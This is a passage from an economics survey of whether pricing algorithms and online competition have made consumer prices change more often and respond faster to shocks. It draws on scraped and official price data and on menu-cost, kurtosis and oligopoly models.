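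Suppliers' prices can create the same delay. The manufacturer's largest customers needed two to three months' notice of its new price list to publish their own prices in January. Even a distributor with excellent pricing software would have received new costs from this supplier only once a year. If suppliers adopted the software too, their customers would see cost changes sooner, so the effect of algorithms on consumer prices depends partly on how many wholesalers and manufacturers use them.

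### Gorodnichenko's limits of e-commerce

In *More Amazon Effects* (2018), the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko agreed that e-commerce would make consumer prices more flexible, but gave reasons to doubt that they would become as flexible as commodity prices. He was commenting on research by Alberto Cavallo, who had found that competition from Amazon led Walmart to change its prices more often.

He argued that online sellers face almost no menu cost, yet many still keep their prices fixed. Amazon dominated bookselling, yet its book prices remained rather sticky. He suggested that sellers fear alienating customers by breaking an unwritten agreement about prices. The evidence on books was already old, from a 2012 study, but later findings support the general point. Pavlovova (2023) found that prices at four online grocers changed between about 3 and 11 times a year, depending on the retailer, even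 counting temporary changes. Pavlovova also suspects that the sellers fear losing customers' favour.

Ray, Snir and Levy (2023), in *Retail Pricing Format and Rigidity of Regular Prices*, compared three Montreal supermarkets within a kilometre of one another that served the same customers. By the stores' own definitions of a regular price, the chance that one changed in a given week ranged from 4.1 percent at a store built around promotions to 13.4 percent at one that advertised everyday low prices. Filtering out temporary cuts narrowed the range to 3.6 to 4.5 percent, so much of the gap reflected what each store called a regular price. The stores still changed prices at different rates, and the researchers think that switching pricing strategies is prohibitively expensive. A retailer that installs new software is therefore likely to use it to carry out its existing strategy.

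Gorodnichenko also argued that slow sellers hold back fast ones. Amazon may have pushed Walmart to reprice more often, but Walmart could also slow Amazon down, because a seller that moves far from its competitors' prices loses customers or profit. This argument depended partly on Walmart's shops being slow to change prices, and electronic labels are removing the physical reason for that. Walmart can now follow Amazon within minutes if it chooses. Whether slow rivals still hold back fast ones will depend more on promises like Furner's and on how often slower firms review their prices.

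Online competition was also weaker than one would expect given how easy it is to compare prices. On one day in August 2018, Gorodnichenko found the same model of Samsung phone for sale at prices from $603 to $878. Without tax and shipping, the range was still $603 to $791. Retailers can avoid comparison by selling their own brands, and Apple and IKEA avoided it by keeping their products off Amazon. A program that matches rivals' prices is of little use when no rival sells the same product.

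Gorodnichenko's last argument was that many services, including health care, education and housing, cannot be delivered online. These services made up roughly half of consumer spending, and he expected their prices to stay as rigid as before. Hotels are the clearest evidence against this. They serve guests in person, but software can still set their prices, and Bank of England figures show that British hotels reprice far more often than they did in 2005.

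Hotels may be unusual, however. Barbers also lose revenue when a chair is empty, but they see the same customers every few weeks and have more to lose by annoying them with price changes. Their main cost is labour, and many are too small to buy pricing software. Some American landlords already set rents with software, but leases limit how often a tenant's rent can change. Insurers, governments and institutions often set health care and education prices for a year at a time. Gorodnichenko's half therefore overstates the share of spending where algorithms cannot set prices, but many of the prices in it will probably continue to change about once a year.

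## Are prices changing more often? Evidence from scraped and official price data

Cheaper repricing affects inflation only if firms use it to change their regular prices more often. Large American retailers did so between 2008 and 2017. For consumer prices as a whole, the evidence of a lasting rise in the frequency of price changes is much weaker, partly because the biggest recent increase came with the inflation of 2021 to 2023 and mostly reversed as inflation fell.

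### How researchers build a scraped-price dataset

Scraped prices are prices that a program collects from retailers' websites. Much of what economists have learned from them comes from the Billion Prices Project at Harvard and MIT and from PriceStats, a private firm. Cavallo (2018), the study Gorodnichenko was commenting on, used data from both.

The program visits each retailer's site every day and records the price of each product. Researchers sort the products into the categories that statistical offices use, such as bread and cereals, and calculate the share of prices in each category that changed that month. They then average the categories, giving more weight to the ones households spend more on.

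Cavallo's retailers are large chains that sell both in shops and online, and chains of this kind still make most retail sales. Their online prices are a fair guide to their shop prices. In earlier work on 50 retailers in ten countries, Cavallo found that the online price matched the price in a randomly chosen shop about 72 percent of the time.

Researchers also have to filter out temporary sales. In official American data, the price collector notes when a price is a sale price. Cavallo used a formula from Nakamura and Steinsson that removes V-shaped movements, in which a price drops and climbs back within a month. Suppose the kettle shop cuts its price from £30 to £25 on 3 June and returns it to £30 on 17 June. The formula treats the regular price as £30 throughout and counts no change.

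Pricing software makes it harder to separate regular price changes from temporary ones. A shop that follows a rival from £30 to £27, then to £28.50 and then to £28 has no obvious regular price, and a filter may count every move as a regular change. Some of the extra "regular" changes at shops that use algorithms could therefore be short-lived reactions to rivals. Cavallo found a similar trend with other filters, but they all assume that a regular price exists.

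A website also shows what a product costs but not how many people buy it, so within a category an unpopular toaster counts as much as the bestseller. Household panels, in which shoppers record their purchases, fill part of this gap. SUERF's *E-commerce and Price Setting* (2023) uses one to compare the prices of everyday products online and in shops. Retailers' sites leave out rents, health care, haircuts and most other services, whose prices change least. They also leave out discounts for particular customers, such as the kettle shop's vouchers, which official price collectors miss too.

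Official price data cover far more of what people buy than scraped data do, but they are collected less often. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) regularly records the prices of about 90,000 goods and services in more than 80 urban areas. These make up about 70 percent of consumer spending, according to *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.* (Montag and Villar, 2026). Outside the three largest areas, collectors check most products other than food and energy only every two months.

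### Large American retailers, 2008 to 2017

The monthly frequency of regular price changes at the retailers Cavallo studied rose from 15.4 percent in 2008–10 to 27.4 percent in 2014–17. The implied duration of a price, which Cavallo calculated as 1 divided by the frequency, fell from 6.48 to 3.65 months. The logarithmic formula gives slightly shorter durations of 6.0 and 3.1 months. Price increases and price cuts both became more common.

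The change varied widely between sectors. Cavallo reports the durations below, and the frequencies are 1 divided by each duration.

| Sector | Duration, 2008–10 | Duration, 2014–17 | Frequency, 2008–10 | Frequency, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and soft drinks | 6.4 months | 6.4 months | 16% | 16% |
| Clothing and footwear | 6.2 | 5.3 | 16% | 19% |
| Furnishings and household goods | 14.2 | 5.9 | 7% | 17% |
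| Health and medical | 12.1 | 8.5 | 8% | 12% |
| Transport goods | 3.6 | 1.8 | 28% | 56% |
| Recreation and electronics | 13.1 | 5.5 | 8% | 18% |
| Miscellaneous goods | 13.7 | 7.8 | 7% | 13% |
| All sectors | 6.48 | 3.65 | 15.4% | 27.4% |

The overall frequency of 27.4 percent is higher than that of every sector except transport goods, which probably include motor fuel. Fuel prices changed often long before algorithmic pricing. Transport goods probably account for around half of the rise in the average, or more. A simple average of the other six sectors rises from about 10 to about 16 percent. This is still a large increase, but even at the higher rate a typical price lasts about half a year.

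Apart from transport, the sectors where the frequency of price changes rose most are those where online retailers have large market shares. Electronics prices began to change more often in 2011, and prices of household goods followed. Food prices lasted as long in 2014–17 as they had in 2008–10. Shoppers bought very little food online in those years, although food prices seemed to start changing more often after 2015, when Amazon expanded its grocery business. Retailers cut prices unusually often during the recession of late 2008 and early 2009, and Cavallo finds an even larger increase in the frequency of price changes after excluding the recession period.

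Retailers made slightly smaller changes as they made more of them. The average regular price change, up or down, shrank from 17.5 to 15.0 percent. This is the direction that the menu-cost model predicts when repricing becomes cheaper, but the fall is too small for cheaper repricing to be the whole story. In the simplest version of the model, the gap between a firm's price and its ideal price wanders at random until it reaches a threshold, and then the firm reprices. A threshold half as wide takes a quarter of the time to reach. If the shocks stay the same size,

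frequency × (average size of change)² = a constant

Prices changed 1.78 times as often. If the retailers' ideal prices had been no more volatile than before, the average change should have shrunk to about 13.1 percent. The actual average was larger, so ideal prices probably moved more too, as they would if rivals were also repricing more often.

To test the link with online competition, Cavallo used a program to search Amazon for nearly 50,000 products that Walmart sold online. It pasted each product's description into the search box, as a customer comparing prices might, and recorded whether Amazon itself sold a match. It found matches for about 17,500. Counting sales as price changes, the average Walmart price between 2016 and 2018 lasted about 28 days. Prices of products with a match on Amazon lasted about 5.5 days less, or roughly 20 percent. The gap was about 12 percent in food, over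 40 percent in clothing and not statistically significant in health products. Walmart also passed on changes in fuel prices and exchange rates more fully for the matched products, and charged more uniform prices for them across the country.

Cavallo warns that being easy to find on Amazon may be a proxy for some characteristic unrelated to competition. A well-known shampoo, for example, is easier to find there than Walmart's own brand, and its price might change more often anyway because the manufacturer runs promotions. Cavallo is fairly confident in the measure because the program did what a real customer would do, but that does not rule out this alternative explanation. The test also compares products at one company over a single period, so it cannot show that Walmart changed prices more often as Amazon grew, and it does not identify which prices an algorithm set.

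### Sellers on price-comparison sites

Cavallo's retailers were moving closer to online sellers in how often they changed prices. Gorodnichenko, Viacheslav Sheremirov and Oleksandr Talavera studied prices from 2010 to 2012 on a leading American price-comparison site. Cavallo reports their finding that an online price lasted about 3.5 months, compared with 7.6 months for similar products in official data. The official figures were several years older, so part of the gap may reflect changes over time. Price changes were about the same size online as in shops.

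The three economists also found that online prices did not respond to monetary policy news, even though such news should eventually affect demand and online sellers could change prices at almost no cost and did so twice as often as shops. But the Federal Reserve held its policy rate near zero throughout those years, so none of the news was an actual change in the rate. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how online sellers would react to steep rate rises like those that began in 2022. It does suggest that the extra price changes online came mostly from conditions in each seller's own market.

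### Hotels and the Swiss price index

Hotels show the clearest increase in how often prices change. The rise in British hotel repricing since 2005 is far larger than inflation or a change in sampling could plausibly explain. Hotels have used software to manage their rates for years, and an empty room earns nothing, so algorithms probably account for most of the increase.

The effect on overall price stickiness is much smaller. If hotels account for 2 percent of consumer spending, a rise from 15 to 80 percent in the share of rates that change each month adds 1.3 percentage points to the average frequency. It may not change the median at all, since the median depends on products in the middle of the range, and hotels have moved from below it to far above it.

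*Price Setting Before and During the Pandemic* (Rudolf and Seiler, 2022) uses the records behind Switzerland's official consumer price index from 2008 to 2020. It finds that prices changed more often over the decade, particularly for products where the statistical office had switched from collecting prices in shops to collecting them online. Rudolf and Seiler attribute this to the rise of e-commerce, and the finding fits Cavallo's. But the switch itself could raise the measured frequency. If an online shop had always changed its prices more often than a physical shop, the official figures would rise when collectors moved from one to the other, even though neither seller had changed its behaviour.

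The same problem affects American data. In March 2019 the BLS began using prices that a department store supplied directly, and the measured frequency of price changes for clothing jumped and never fell back. Montag and Villar think the new source probably explains the jump. Someone looking only at clothing might have mistaken it for an effect of pricing software.

### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

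Firms reprice more often when inflation is high, whatever technology they use, so a rise in the frequency of price changes during 2022 is weak evidence about the effect of algorithms. A lasting effect of algorithms would show up as more frequent price changes even after inflation had come down.

In the American records that Montag and Villar analysed, about 10 percent of prices in the median product category changed each month in the year before the pandemic, excluding sales. This share averaged 14 percent in the first four months of the pandemic, peaked at just over 20 percent in early 2022, and averaged about 13 percent between January and August 2024. Inflation was also still above its pre-pandemic level in 2024, which probably explains some of the remaining increase of about three percentage points.

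The size of the jump is harder to explain. Montag and Villar fitted a menu-cost model to data from before the pandemic and ran it with the inflation of the following years. The model predicted that the frequency of price changes would rise by a few percentage points, but it rose by more than ten. An earlier study had found that this kind of model matched the high inflation of the late 1970s and early 1980s quite well. Prices changed more often in 2021 and 2022 than at the peak of that earlier period. Firms also cut prices more often than at any other time since 1978, although the model predicts that price cuts become rarer when inflation rises.

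Montag and Villar could match the average frequency of price changes since 2020 by assuming that repricing had become cheaper and that individual firms faced larger shocks, but their model still could not reproduce the steep rise and fall within the period. Pricing software would make repricing cheaper. But the pandemic also closed some industries, overwhelmed others and disrupted supply chains for particular products, and Montag and Villar suspect that their model leaves out some of these shocks. Their records do not identify the firms that used algorithms, so the data cannot separate the effect of software from that of the pandemic. The pandemic seems the likelier explanation for most of the jump, since the effect of a permanent fall in the cost of repricing should not have reversed within two years.

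The extra price changes raised inflation less than their number suggests. Montag and Villar found that the share of changes that were increases mattered more in the American inflation surge than how often prices changed. For example, suppose 10 percent of prices change each month, and every change is an increase or a cut of 10 percent. If 55 percent of the changes are increases, the average change is +1 percent and monthly inflation is 0.1 percent. Doubling the frequency of changes would raise inflation to 0.2 percent, while raising the share of increases to 70 percent would raise it to 0.4 percent.

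The euro area saw a similar but smaller increase. The monthly frequency of price changes, excluding sales, rose by about half, to 12 percent in 2022. Gautier and colleagues found a statistically significant increase that year in more than two thirds of product categories. The increase was largest for food, at 7 percentage points above the 2019 average, compared with 3 to 3.5 points for services and for industrial goods other than energy. Peak inflation would have been almost one percentage point lower if firms had not started repricing more often, according to Central Banking's *Price change frequency upped inflation post-Covid* (2026), a report on the same research.

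By 2024, the frequency of price changes was close to its old level for food and industrial goods but still about 2 percentage points higher for services. That is a large increase from about 6 percent in the ECB's figures for 2010 to 2019. The more ordinary explanation is that wages, which make up much of the cost of services, caught up with inflation late, though algorithmic pricing by hotels and airlines might also have contributed. If wages are the cause, the frequency should keep falling as wage growth slows. If it settles 2 points higher, the case for a lasting change will be stronger.

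### Supermarket websites in Europe

The ECB built a scraping tool to monitor food prices during the surge. It collects several thousand prices a day from supermarket websites for the Daily Price Dataset. In *Monitoring food price changes in the euro area in real time*, a Banque de France article, Gautier and Prades (2025) used 63 million of these prices from Germany, France, Italy and Spain between April 2022 and December 2024. They found that, excluding temporary changes, an average product changed price three times a year, or about once every four months.

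In the ECB's official figures for 2010 to 2019, by contrast, prices of processed food lasted about ten months. That is more than twice as long as in the scraped data, but the difference is weak evidence that supermarket prices have become more flexible. The scraped data begin in the middle of the surge, when food prices were changing most often, and they come from a few large chains, while official collectors visit many kinds of shop. Gautier and Prades found that price rises became more frequent during the surge but stayed the same size. The frequency of price changes returned to normal from mid-2023, with about as many cuts as rises. New technology isn't needed to explain this pattern.

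Official data can also show food prices lasting only a few months. Martins and Quelhas (2026), in *Consumer price-setting behaviour*, found that about one in four of the food prices behind Portugal's consumer price index changed each month. Excluding promotions, one in five did, which implies that a price lasts about four and a half months. Food prices differ so much between countries and shops that a figure for one place is weak evidence of a trend.

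The main advantage of the ECB's scraped prices is that they are available the next day, while researchers usually get official price records much later. *Catching the repricing wave* (Wieland, 2026), which the ECB published on 2 November, again uses daily supermarket prices.

### Spending has moved towards stickier prices

The average frequency of price changes could stay the same even if every product changed price more often, as long as people shifted their spending toward products whose prices rarely change. *The Price-change Statistics We've Weighted For* (Cotton and Garga, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper, shows that something close to this happened in the United States between 1978 and 2024.

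The average frequency is the sum, over all products, of each product's frequency *f* multiplied by its share of spending *w*. For products that stay in the basket, the change in the average has three parts:

change in average = Σ *w* × Δ*f* + Σ *f* × Δ*w* + Σ Δ*f* × Δ*w*

Here *f* and *w* are the values in the first year, and Δ is the change since then. Suppose people spend 60 percent of their money on goods, of which 30 percent change price each month, and 40 percent on services, of which 6 percent do. The average is 20.4 percent. If the frequency then rises to 36 percent for goods and 8 percent for services, but services grow to 60 percent of spending, the average falls to 19.2 percent even though prices change more often in both categories.

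Cotton and Garga had access to monthly price records and the detailed spending weights that the BLS uses. Their results, in percentage points and without sales, were as follows:

| | All products | Without petrol and used cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency, 1978 | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| Individual products changing price more often | +5.6 | +3.5 |
| Spending shifting towards stickier products | −4.7 | −3.1 |
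| Interaction of the two | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Products entering and leaving the basket | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average frequency, 2024 | 26.9 | 20.3 |

These figures are much higher than Montag and Villar's 13 percent for 2024 because they are means rather than medians. Petrol and used cars raise them most.

Services other than travel account for most of the shift in spending. Earlier studies missed this shift because they used a single year's spending weights throughout. Cotton and Garga calculate that fixing the weights overstates the decline in monetary policy's effect on output since 1978 by 25 percentage points. They conclude that overall price stickiness is unchanged.

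That conclusion is right about the average, but it understates how much firms have changed. Inflation was much higher in 1978 than in 2024, so if prices changed about as often in both years, they had probably become more flexible for any given rate of inflation. Cotton and Garga found that individual products changed price more often in the mid-2010s than in 1978, despite lower inflation. Something other than inflation must have contributed, possibly computers, barcodes or larger retail chains, most of which came before modern pricing algorithms.

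Cotton and Garga's average from official data peaked at 29 percent in 2008, during the oil price boom, and then declined until 2016, even though Cavallo's retailers repriced more and more often over much of that period. Part of the decline came from a fall in relative spending on hotels and other lodging, whose prices change often. The rest of the difference between the two trends probably reflects coverage. Cavallo's data exclude the services on which Americans spend much of their money, and his fastest-changing sectors, such as electronics, are a small part of household budgets, so faster repricing by large retailers was not enough to raise the official average.

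### How much of the rise to credit to algorithms

The increase in price changes that Cavallo found came too early for machine learning to explain much of it, because AI pricing jobs were still a tiny share of American pricing jobs at the time. Simple programs that track and respond to rivals' prices were already common enough to contribute, and they fit the evidence that products with a close rival on Amazon changed price more often. But Walmart managers who checked Amazon's website and adjusted prices by hand could also have produced part of this pattern.

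The Walmart comparison allows a rough estimate of the effect on consumer prices overall. A price that lasts 20 percent less time changes 25 percent more often. Goods make up about a third of American consumer spending. If 15 percent of their regular prices changed each month beforehand, and online competition had the same effect on all of them, the average monthly frequency of price changes across all spending would rise by about 1.25 percentage points. Hotels could add about as much again if pricing at American hotels had changed as much as at British ones.

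Together these give about 2.5 points, which is probably too high. The Walmart effect includes competition unrelated to software, and Cavallo found no lasting change in food, the largest category of everyday goods. The study of electronic shelf labels at an American grocery chain also found essentially no change in pricing. A reasonable guess is that algorithms have added one to two percentage points to the mean frequency since 2008, and less to the median.

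If algorithms raised the median monthly frequency of price changes, excluding sales, from 10 to 11 percent, the implied duration of prices would fall from 9.5 to 8.6 months. In the Calvo model, the share of firms that had not repriced a year after a shock would fall from 28 to 25 percent. A central bank would struggle to notice a change that small amid everything else that has affected inflation since 2020.

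The estimate covers only the years with available data, and the American official records in these studies end in mid-2024. The BLS suspended outside researchers' access to them that year. Walmart has since put digital labels in thousands of stores, and nearly a third of British firms expect to use market-responsive pricing by early 2027. If those changes make regular prices more flexible, the effect will probably appear first in daily scraped prices, and most clearly in food, where the American chains had barely changed how often they adjusted prices by 2017.

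## Why more frequent price changes need not make the price level more flexible

Suppose a hotel's software resets the price of a standard room every hour. It charges £110 when bookings are ahead of their usual pace and £90 when they are behind, and the price averages £100 over the month. Then wages and energy costs rise by 5 percent across the economy. Bookings do not change, so the average price stays at £100 until a manager raises the two prices. The hundreds of price changes a month have added nothing to aggregate price flexibility, which is how far and how fast the overall price level responds to an economy-wide shock.

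Real software would do somewhat better. In a recession bookings would fall, so the hotel would charge £90 more often and its average price would drop without a manager deciding to cut it. A rise in costs does not show up in the booking data, so the software responds to it only if someone has made costs one of its inputs.

In Alvarez and Lippi's *Temporary Price Changes, Inflation Regimes, and the Propagation of Monetary Shocks*, each firm chooses a plan made up of two prices. It can switch between them for free but pays a menu cost to change the plan. Firms in the model change prices often, but mostly temporarily, and the overall price level remains only modestly flexible. Alvarez and Lippi find that the model fits Argentine consumer prices across a wide range of inflation rates. Pricing software that moves prices between a floor and a ceiling would work in much the same way if managers rarely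 revised those limits.

British hotels show that constant repricing need not change the trend in prices. Lombardelli and Patel found that hotel prices have risen since 2005 about as much as the prices of services that rarely use dynamic pricing. This comparison does not settle whether hotels now react sooner to shocks, because two prices can rise equally over twenty years and still respond to a shock at very different speeds. Savagar and colleagues leave open whether flexible individual prices lead to a flexible price level.

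### Which prices change

Conversely, a few price changes can move the whole price level. Suppose 100 shops each raise their price by 10 percent once it has fallen 10 percent behind the ideal. They last changed prices at different times, so they are spread evenly between zero and 10 percent behind. If the money supply grows by 1 percent and raises every shop's ideal price by the same amount, the ten shops furthest behind reach their limit and raise their prices by 10 percent. The average price rises by 1 percent, even though the other 90 shops keep their prices unchanged, and output does not change.

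In the Calvo model, the ten shops would be picked at random. The shock would leave them 6 percent behind on average instead of 5, so it would add one percentage point to each of their increases and only 0.1 percent to the average price.

The example simplifies one that Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber published in 1987. Golosov and Lucas (2007), in *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*, call the mechanism the selection effect, because the prices that change are the ones furthest from what firms would now choose. They built a more realistic model to fit American price records from 1988 to 1997. Inflation in those years averaged about 2.5 percent a year, yet 22 percent of prices changed each month and the average increase was 9.5 percent. Inflation alone could not explain changes this large and frequent, so they also gave each firm its own productivity fluctuations.

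When the money supply grows in their simulations, the firms with the lowest prices raise them by a lot. Some firms that were about to cut their prices wait, because the rise in costs has made their old prices about right again. The price level catches up quickly, and none of the simulations produces large or lasting effects on output or employment.

Actual selection seems to be much weaker than this. *What does new micro price evidence tell us about inflation dynamics* (Dedola, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of supermarket scanner data from the United States and four euro-area countries. The researchers estimated how far a price was out of line by comparing it with the prices of the same item in nearby shops that had just repriced it. A product that was 10 percent too cheap had only a 15 percent chance of a price rise. The probability rose gradually with the gap, whereas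 in the simplest menu-cost model it would jump to certainty once the gap reached the firm's threshold.

Pricing software could strengthen selection, because a program that checks every product overnight will find the badly mispriced ones that a busy manager misses. It could also weaken selection if most of its price changes are moves of a few pence that bring prices little closer to where they should be.

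### The kurtosis formula

Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi (2014), in *Small and Large Price Changes and the Propagation of Monetary Shocks*, combined frequency and selection in one formula. In a broad class of models, the total effect on output of a small, unexpected and permanent monetary shock is

*M* = (*δ* / 6*ε*) × (kurtosis of price changes / number of price changes per year)

Here *M* is the total output gained or lost until prices have caught up, and *δ* is the size of the shock. The elasticity of labour supply, 1/*ε*, measures how readily people work more when wages rise and does not depend on how firms set prices.

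Kurtosis measures how much a set of price changes mixes very small and very large ones. When increases and cuts are equally common, it is the average of the fourth powers of the changes, divided by the square of the average squared change. If every price change is 10 percent up or down, the kurtosis is 1. If 80 percent of changes are 2 percent and the rest are 20 percent, it is about 4.6.

In Golosov–Lucas models, each firm waits until its price reaches the threshold, so all changes are about the same size and their kurtosis is 1. In the Calvo model it is 6, because some firms get to reprice when their prices are almost right and make tiny changes that have little effect on the price level, while others wait a long time and then make very large changes. With the same frequency of price changes, a monetary shock therefore affects output six times as much in the Calvo model as in Golosov–Lucas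 models. When every price lasts for the same fixed period, as in John Taylor's 1980 model, the kurtosis is 3 and the output effect is half that of the Calvo model, because no firm waits longer than the fixed period.

Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi estimated a kurtosis of about 4 for American price changes and 5 for French ones. In the published version, *The real effects of monetary shocks in sticky price models* (2016), they concluded that a realistic model produces output effects about four times those of the Golosov–Lucas model and about 30 percent below those of the Calvo model.

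Selection thus works much like a higher frequency of price changes. Auclert, Rigato and colleagues (2022), in *New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?*, show that inflation in many menu-cost models responds to small shocks almost exactly as it would in a Calvo model with a suitably chosen frequency. By the kurtosis formula, that frequency is 1.5 times the measured one when kurtosis is 4. The euro area's measured frequency of 8.5 percent a month would then be equivalent to about 12.5 percent, and about a fifth of the adjustment to a shock, instead of a third, would remain after a year.

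The large American retailers that Cavallo studied made 1.85 regular price changes per product a year in 2008–10 and 3.29 in 2014–17. The table applies the formula to both periods, with a 1 percent shock and *ε* equal to 1.

| | Price changes per year | Kurtosis | Total output effect, percent of a year's output | Change from 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–10 | 1.85 | 4 | 0.36 | |
| 2014–17, same kurtosis | 3.29 | 4 | 0.20 | −44% |
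| 2014–17, higher kurtosis | 3.29 | 6 | 0.30 | −16% |

If the kurtosis of price changes, which reflects the mix of small and large changes, had stayed at 4, more frequent repricing would have cut the output effect by 44 percent. If kurtosis had risen to 6, the cut would have been only about 16 percent. Kurtosis would have had to exceed 7.1 to offset the whole gain in flexibility, but it cannot exceed 6 in the models that Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi combined.

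Cavallo did not report the kurtosis of these retailers' price changes, but the share of regular price changes smaller than 1 percent rose only from 6.6 percent in 2008–10 to 8.0 percent in 2014–17. That small rise fits a somewhat higher kurtosis better than a jump from 4 to 6, so most of the extra price changes probably did add flexibility at those retailers.

### Where the formula fails

In *Empirical Investigation of a Sufficient Statistic for Monetary Shocks*, Alvarez, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions that the formula needs:

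- Inflation is close to zero. Low inflation, as in most rich countries before 2021, makes little difference.
- A firm that changes its price moves it all the way to the ideal. Temporary sales break this condition. If firms do not use sales to respond to economy-wide shocks, researchers can leave them out of the frequency and still use the formula. If firms do use them that way, the formula fails.
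- A firm's ideal price drifts in many small steps. Moderate departures from this do little harm, but with frequent large jumps in costs, frequency and kurtosis no longer capture the whole effect.

The formula also holds only for small shocks. After a very large one, nearly every firm reprices at once and output hardly changes. In simulations that Dedola and colleagues describe, the frequency of price changes stayed fairly flat until costs had risen by about 10 percent. The formula also assumes that the shock is permanent, whereas interest-rate changes fade over time. Alvarez, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that this causes an error of less than 10 percent.

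The hotel with two prices violates the second condition, and so does any program that moves a price around a base that managers seldom revise. Counting all those moves as price changes would make the formula greatly understate the effect on output.

When repricing is free, a price that rarely changes may still be flexible. If a firm can reprice at no cost but its costs change only once a year, its price will also change once a year and look sticky in the data. Yet if a monetary shock raised the firm's costs, it would reprice the same day. Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi use a similar example to show that the formula fails where price changes only mirror cost changes. As software brings the cost of repricing closer to zero, both frequency and kurtosis could become poorer guides to flexibility. Direct estimates of how prices respond to shocks would then be more useful, such as the San Francisco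 Fed's finding that industry prices react slightly more to monetary policy where AI pricing is more common.

Alvarez, Ferrara and colleagues tested the formula on about 120 French producer industries and 220 categories of consumer prices. They estimated how much prices in each sector responded to a monetary shock and found that the response was slower where the ratio of kurtosis to frequency was higher. For producer prices, the size of this relationship matched the theory. Other features of the price changes, such as their average size, did not help explain the differences between sectors.

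The consumer price results were weaker. They improved when the researchers left out food, clothing and furniture, where sales and product replacements are common. Many algorithms price these kinds of goods, so the formula is least reliable in some of the sectors that matter most here. Even in the full test, frequency and kurtosis explained only a small part of the differences between sectors. The researchers attribute much of this to measurement error. An American study by Hong and co-authors found that frequency mattered but gave less clear support for kurtosis.

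Kurtosis is also hard to measure. In the French consumer data it averages 5.0 when researchers discard price changes above 25 percent as likely errors, and 6.3 when they discard only those above 35 percent. Allowing for differences between products lowers the 5.0 to 3.4. These choices change the estimate by amounts comparable to the rise from 4 to 6 assumed in the table, so small changes in kurtosis over time would be hard to detect.

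### Software that follows rivals

The formula also leaves out strategic complementarity between rivals. Mongey (2021), in *Market Structure and Monetary Non-neutrality*, shows how much this can matter when a few firms dominate a market, as they often do. In American supermarket data from 2001 to 2011, the typical market (ketchup in one state, for example) had about 40 sellers, but the top two took 66 percent of revenue.

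Suppose that two ketchup makers, Able and Baker, face the same rise in costs. Able's price was already too low, and in a market with many small sellers Able would now raise it sharply. But Baker's price has not moved, so Able would lose customers to Baker if it did that. Able therefore raises its price by less, or waits. This weakens the selection effect, which depends mostly on the firms with the most outdated prices.

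Mongey compared an economy in which every market had two such firms with an ordinary menu-cost economy of many small firms. Both matched the same data, and the frequency, size and kurtosis of price changes were nearly identical in the two. Yet monetary shocks moved output about two and a half times as much in the duopoly economy.

The gap depends largely on firms choosing when to reprice. When Mongey made the timing random, as in the Calvo model, output responses tripled in the economy of many small firms but grew by only about 30 percent in the economy of duopolies, which closed most of the gap. Wang and Werning (2020), in *Dynamic Oligopoly and Price Stickiness*, also assume random timing and find that duopoly has a moderate effect. With a standard description of demand, the price level takes about 40 percent longer to make half of its adjustment in a duopoly than in a market with many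 small firms. In their model, adjustment is slow when rivals react strongly to each other's prices. A firm has little reason to undercut a competitor that will quickly match the cut, so profit margins stay high. Each firm also hesitates to raise its price before the other does.

Wang and Werning caution that market concentration can also speed up price adjustment if it changes the shape of each firm's demand in certain ways. When they fitted the model to evidence on how large and small firms pass on costs, concentration slowed adjustment. The rise in American concentration since 1990 made the output response to monetary shocks about 15 percent larger. Most of this increase came from each firm taking its rivals' current and expected prices into account, and little came from deliberate attempts to influence rivals' future prices.

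Both models assume that firms reprice infrequently, and software that follows rivals may make the price level little stickier if it reprices every hour. Suppose two shops use programs that check each other's prices hourly, and each program sets its price halfway between its rival's price and the price it would choose on costs alone. If both shops' costs justify a rise of 10 percent, both prices are up 5 percent after one hour, 7.5 percent after two hours and 9.9 percent after seven.

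The delay becomes serious when one seller is slow to change prices. If the second shop's manager reviews prices every six months, the first shop's program raises its price by 5 percent and then keeps it near that level until the manager acts. The first shop may change its price many times before then, but never by enough to reflect the new cost.

Most markets probably still mix fast and slow sellers, since only about a fifth of British firms use market-responsive pricing. Following rivals is therefore more likely to slow price adjustment now than if nearly every seller repriced daily. Even then, the speed would depend on the sellers that others follow. If a large chain raises its prices when its costs rise, programs that match it can spread the increase through the market within hours, but if it holds its prices for fear of annoying customers, those programs will keep other sellers' prices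 down too.

In Mongey's model, firms also have a reason to keep prices sticky. When cutting a price is costly, each of two competing firms worries less that the other will undercut it, so both can charge more. Some rigidity is therefore more profitable than none, and the amount that fits the American data is close to what the firms would choose. A company with few rivals might limit how often its software can change prices, even if repricing were free.

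### One price for the whole country

A chain that responds to local conditions changes its prices more often, but these changes largely cancel out in the national average. Suppose a retailer has 100 equal stores and sets a separate price in each. If a factory closes near one store and the most profitable price there falls by 5 percent, the store's price cut lowers the retailer's average price by only 0.05 percent. A price increase at another store, near a new housing estate, partly or fully offsets even that.

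If the chain charged a single national price, which economists call uniform pricing, the factory closure would lower its best price by 0.05 percent, which is hardly worth a change. A 5 percent rise in wholesale costs would still justify a full 5 percent increase. The national price therefore changes less often, but a larger share of its changes reflect nationwide conditions.

Cavallo measured how common uniform pricing across locations was at four large American retailers during one week in March 2018. A program collected the online prices of about 10,000 products in up to 105 ZIP codes, taking only a few minutes per product so that price changes over time would not be mistaken for differences between places. It then compared prices for every pair of locations where a retailer sold the same product.

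| | Amazon | Walmart, Safeway and Best Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with identical prices, all products | 91% | 78% |
| Average price difference, all products | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Pairs with identical prices, food and drink | 84% | 76% |
| Pairs with identical prices, electronics | 99% | 99% |

Nearly all of the variation was in food. Among Walmart's groceries, products that shoppers could easily find on Amazon had identical prices in about 97 percent of pairs, against 91 percent for other groceries. Local conditions mattered much less. Cavallo estimates that unemployment rates in two places would have to differ by about 10 percentage points to affect pricing as much as a product's availability on Amazon. The survey covers a single week, so it cannot show whether uniform pricing was spreading, but Cavallo expects competition from online sellers to keep narrowing local price differences.

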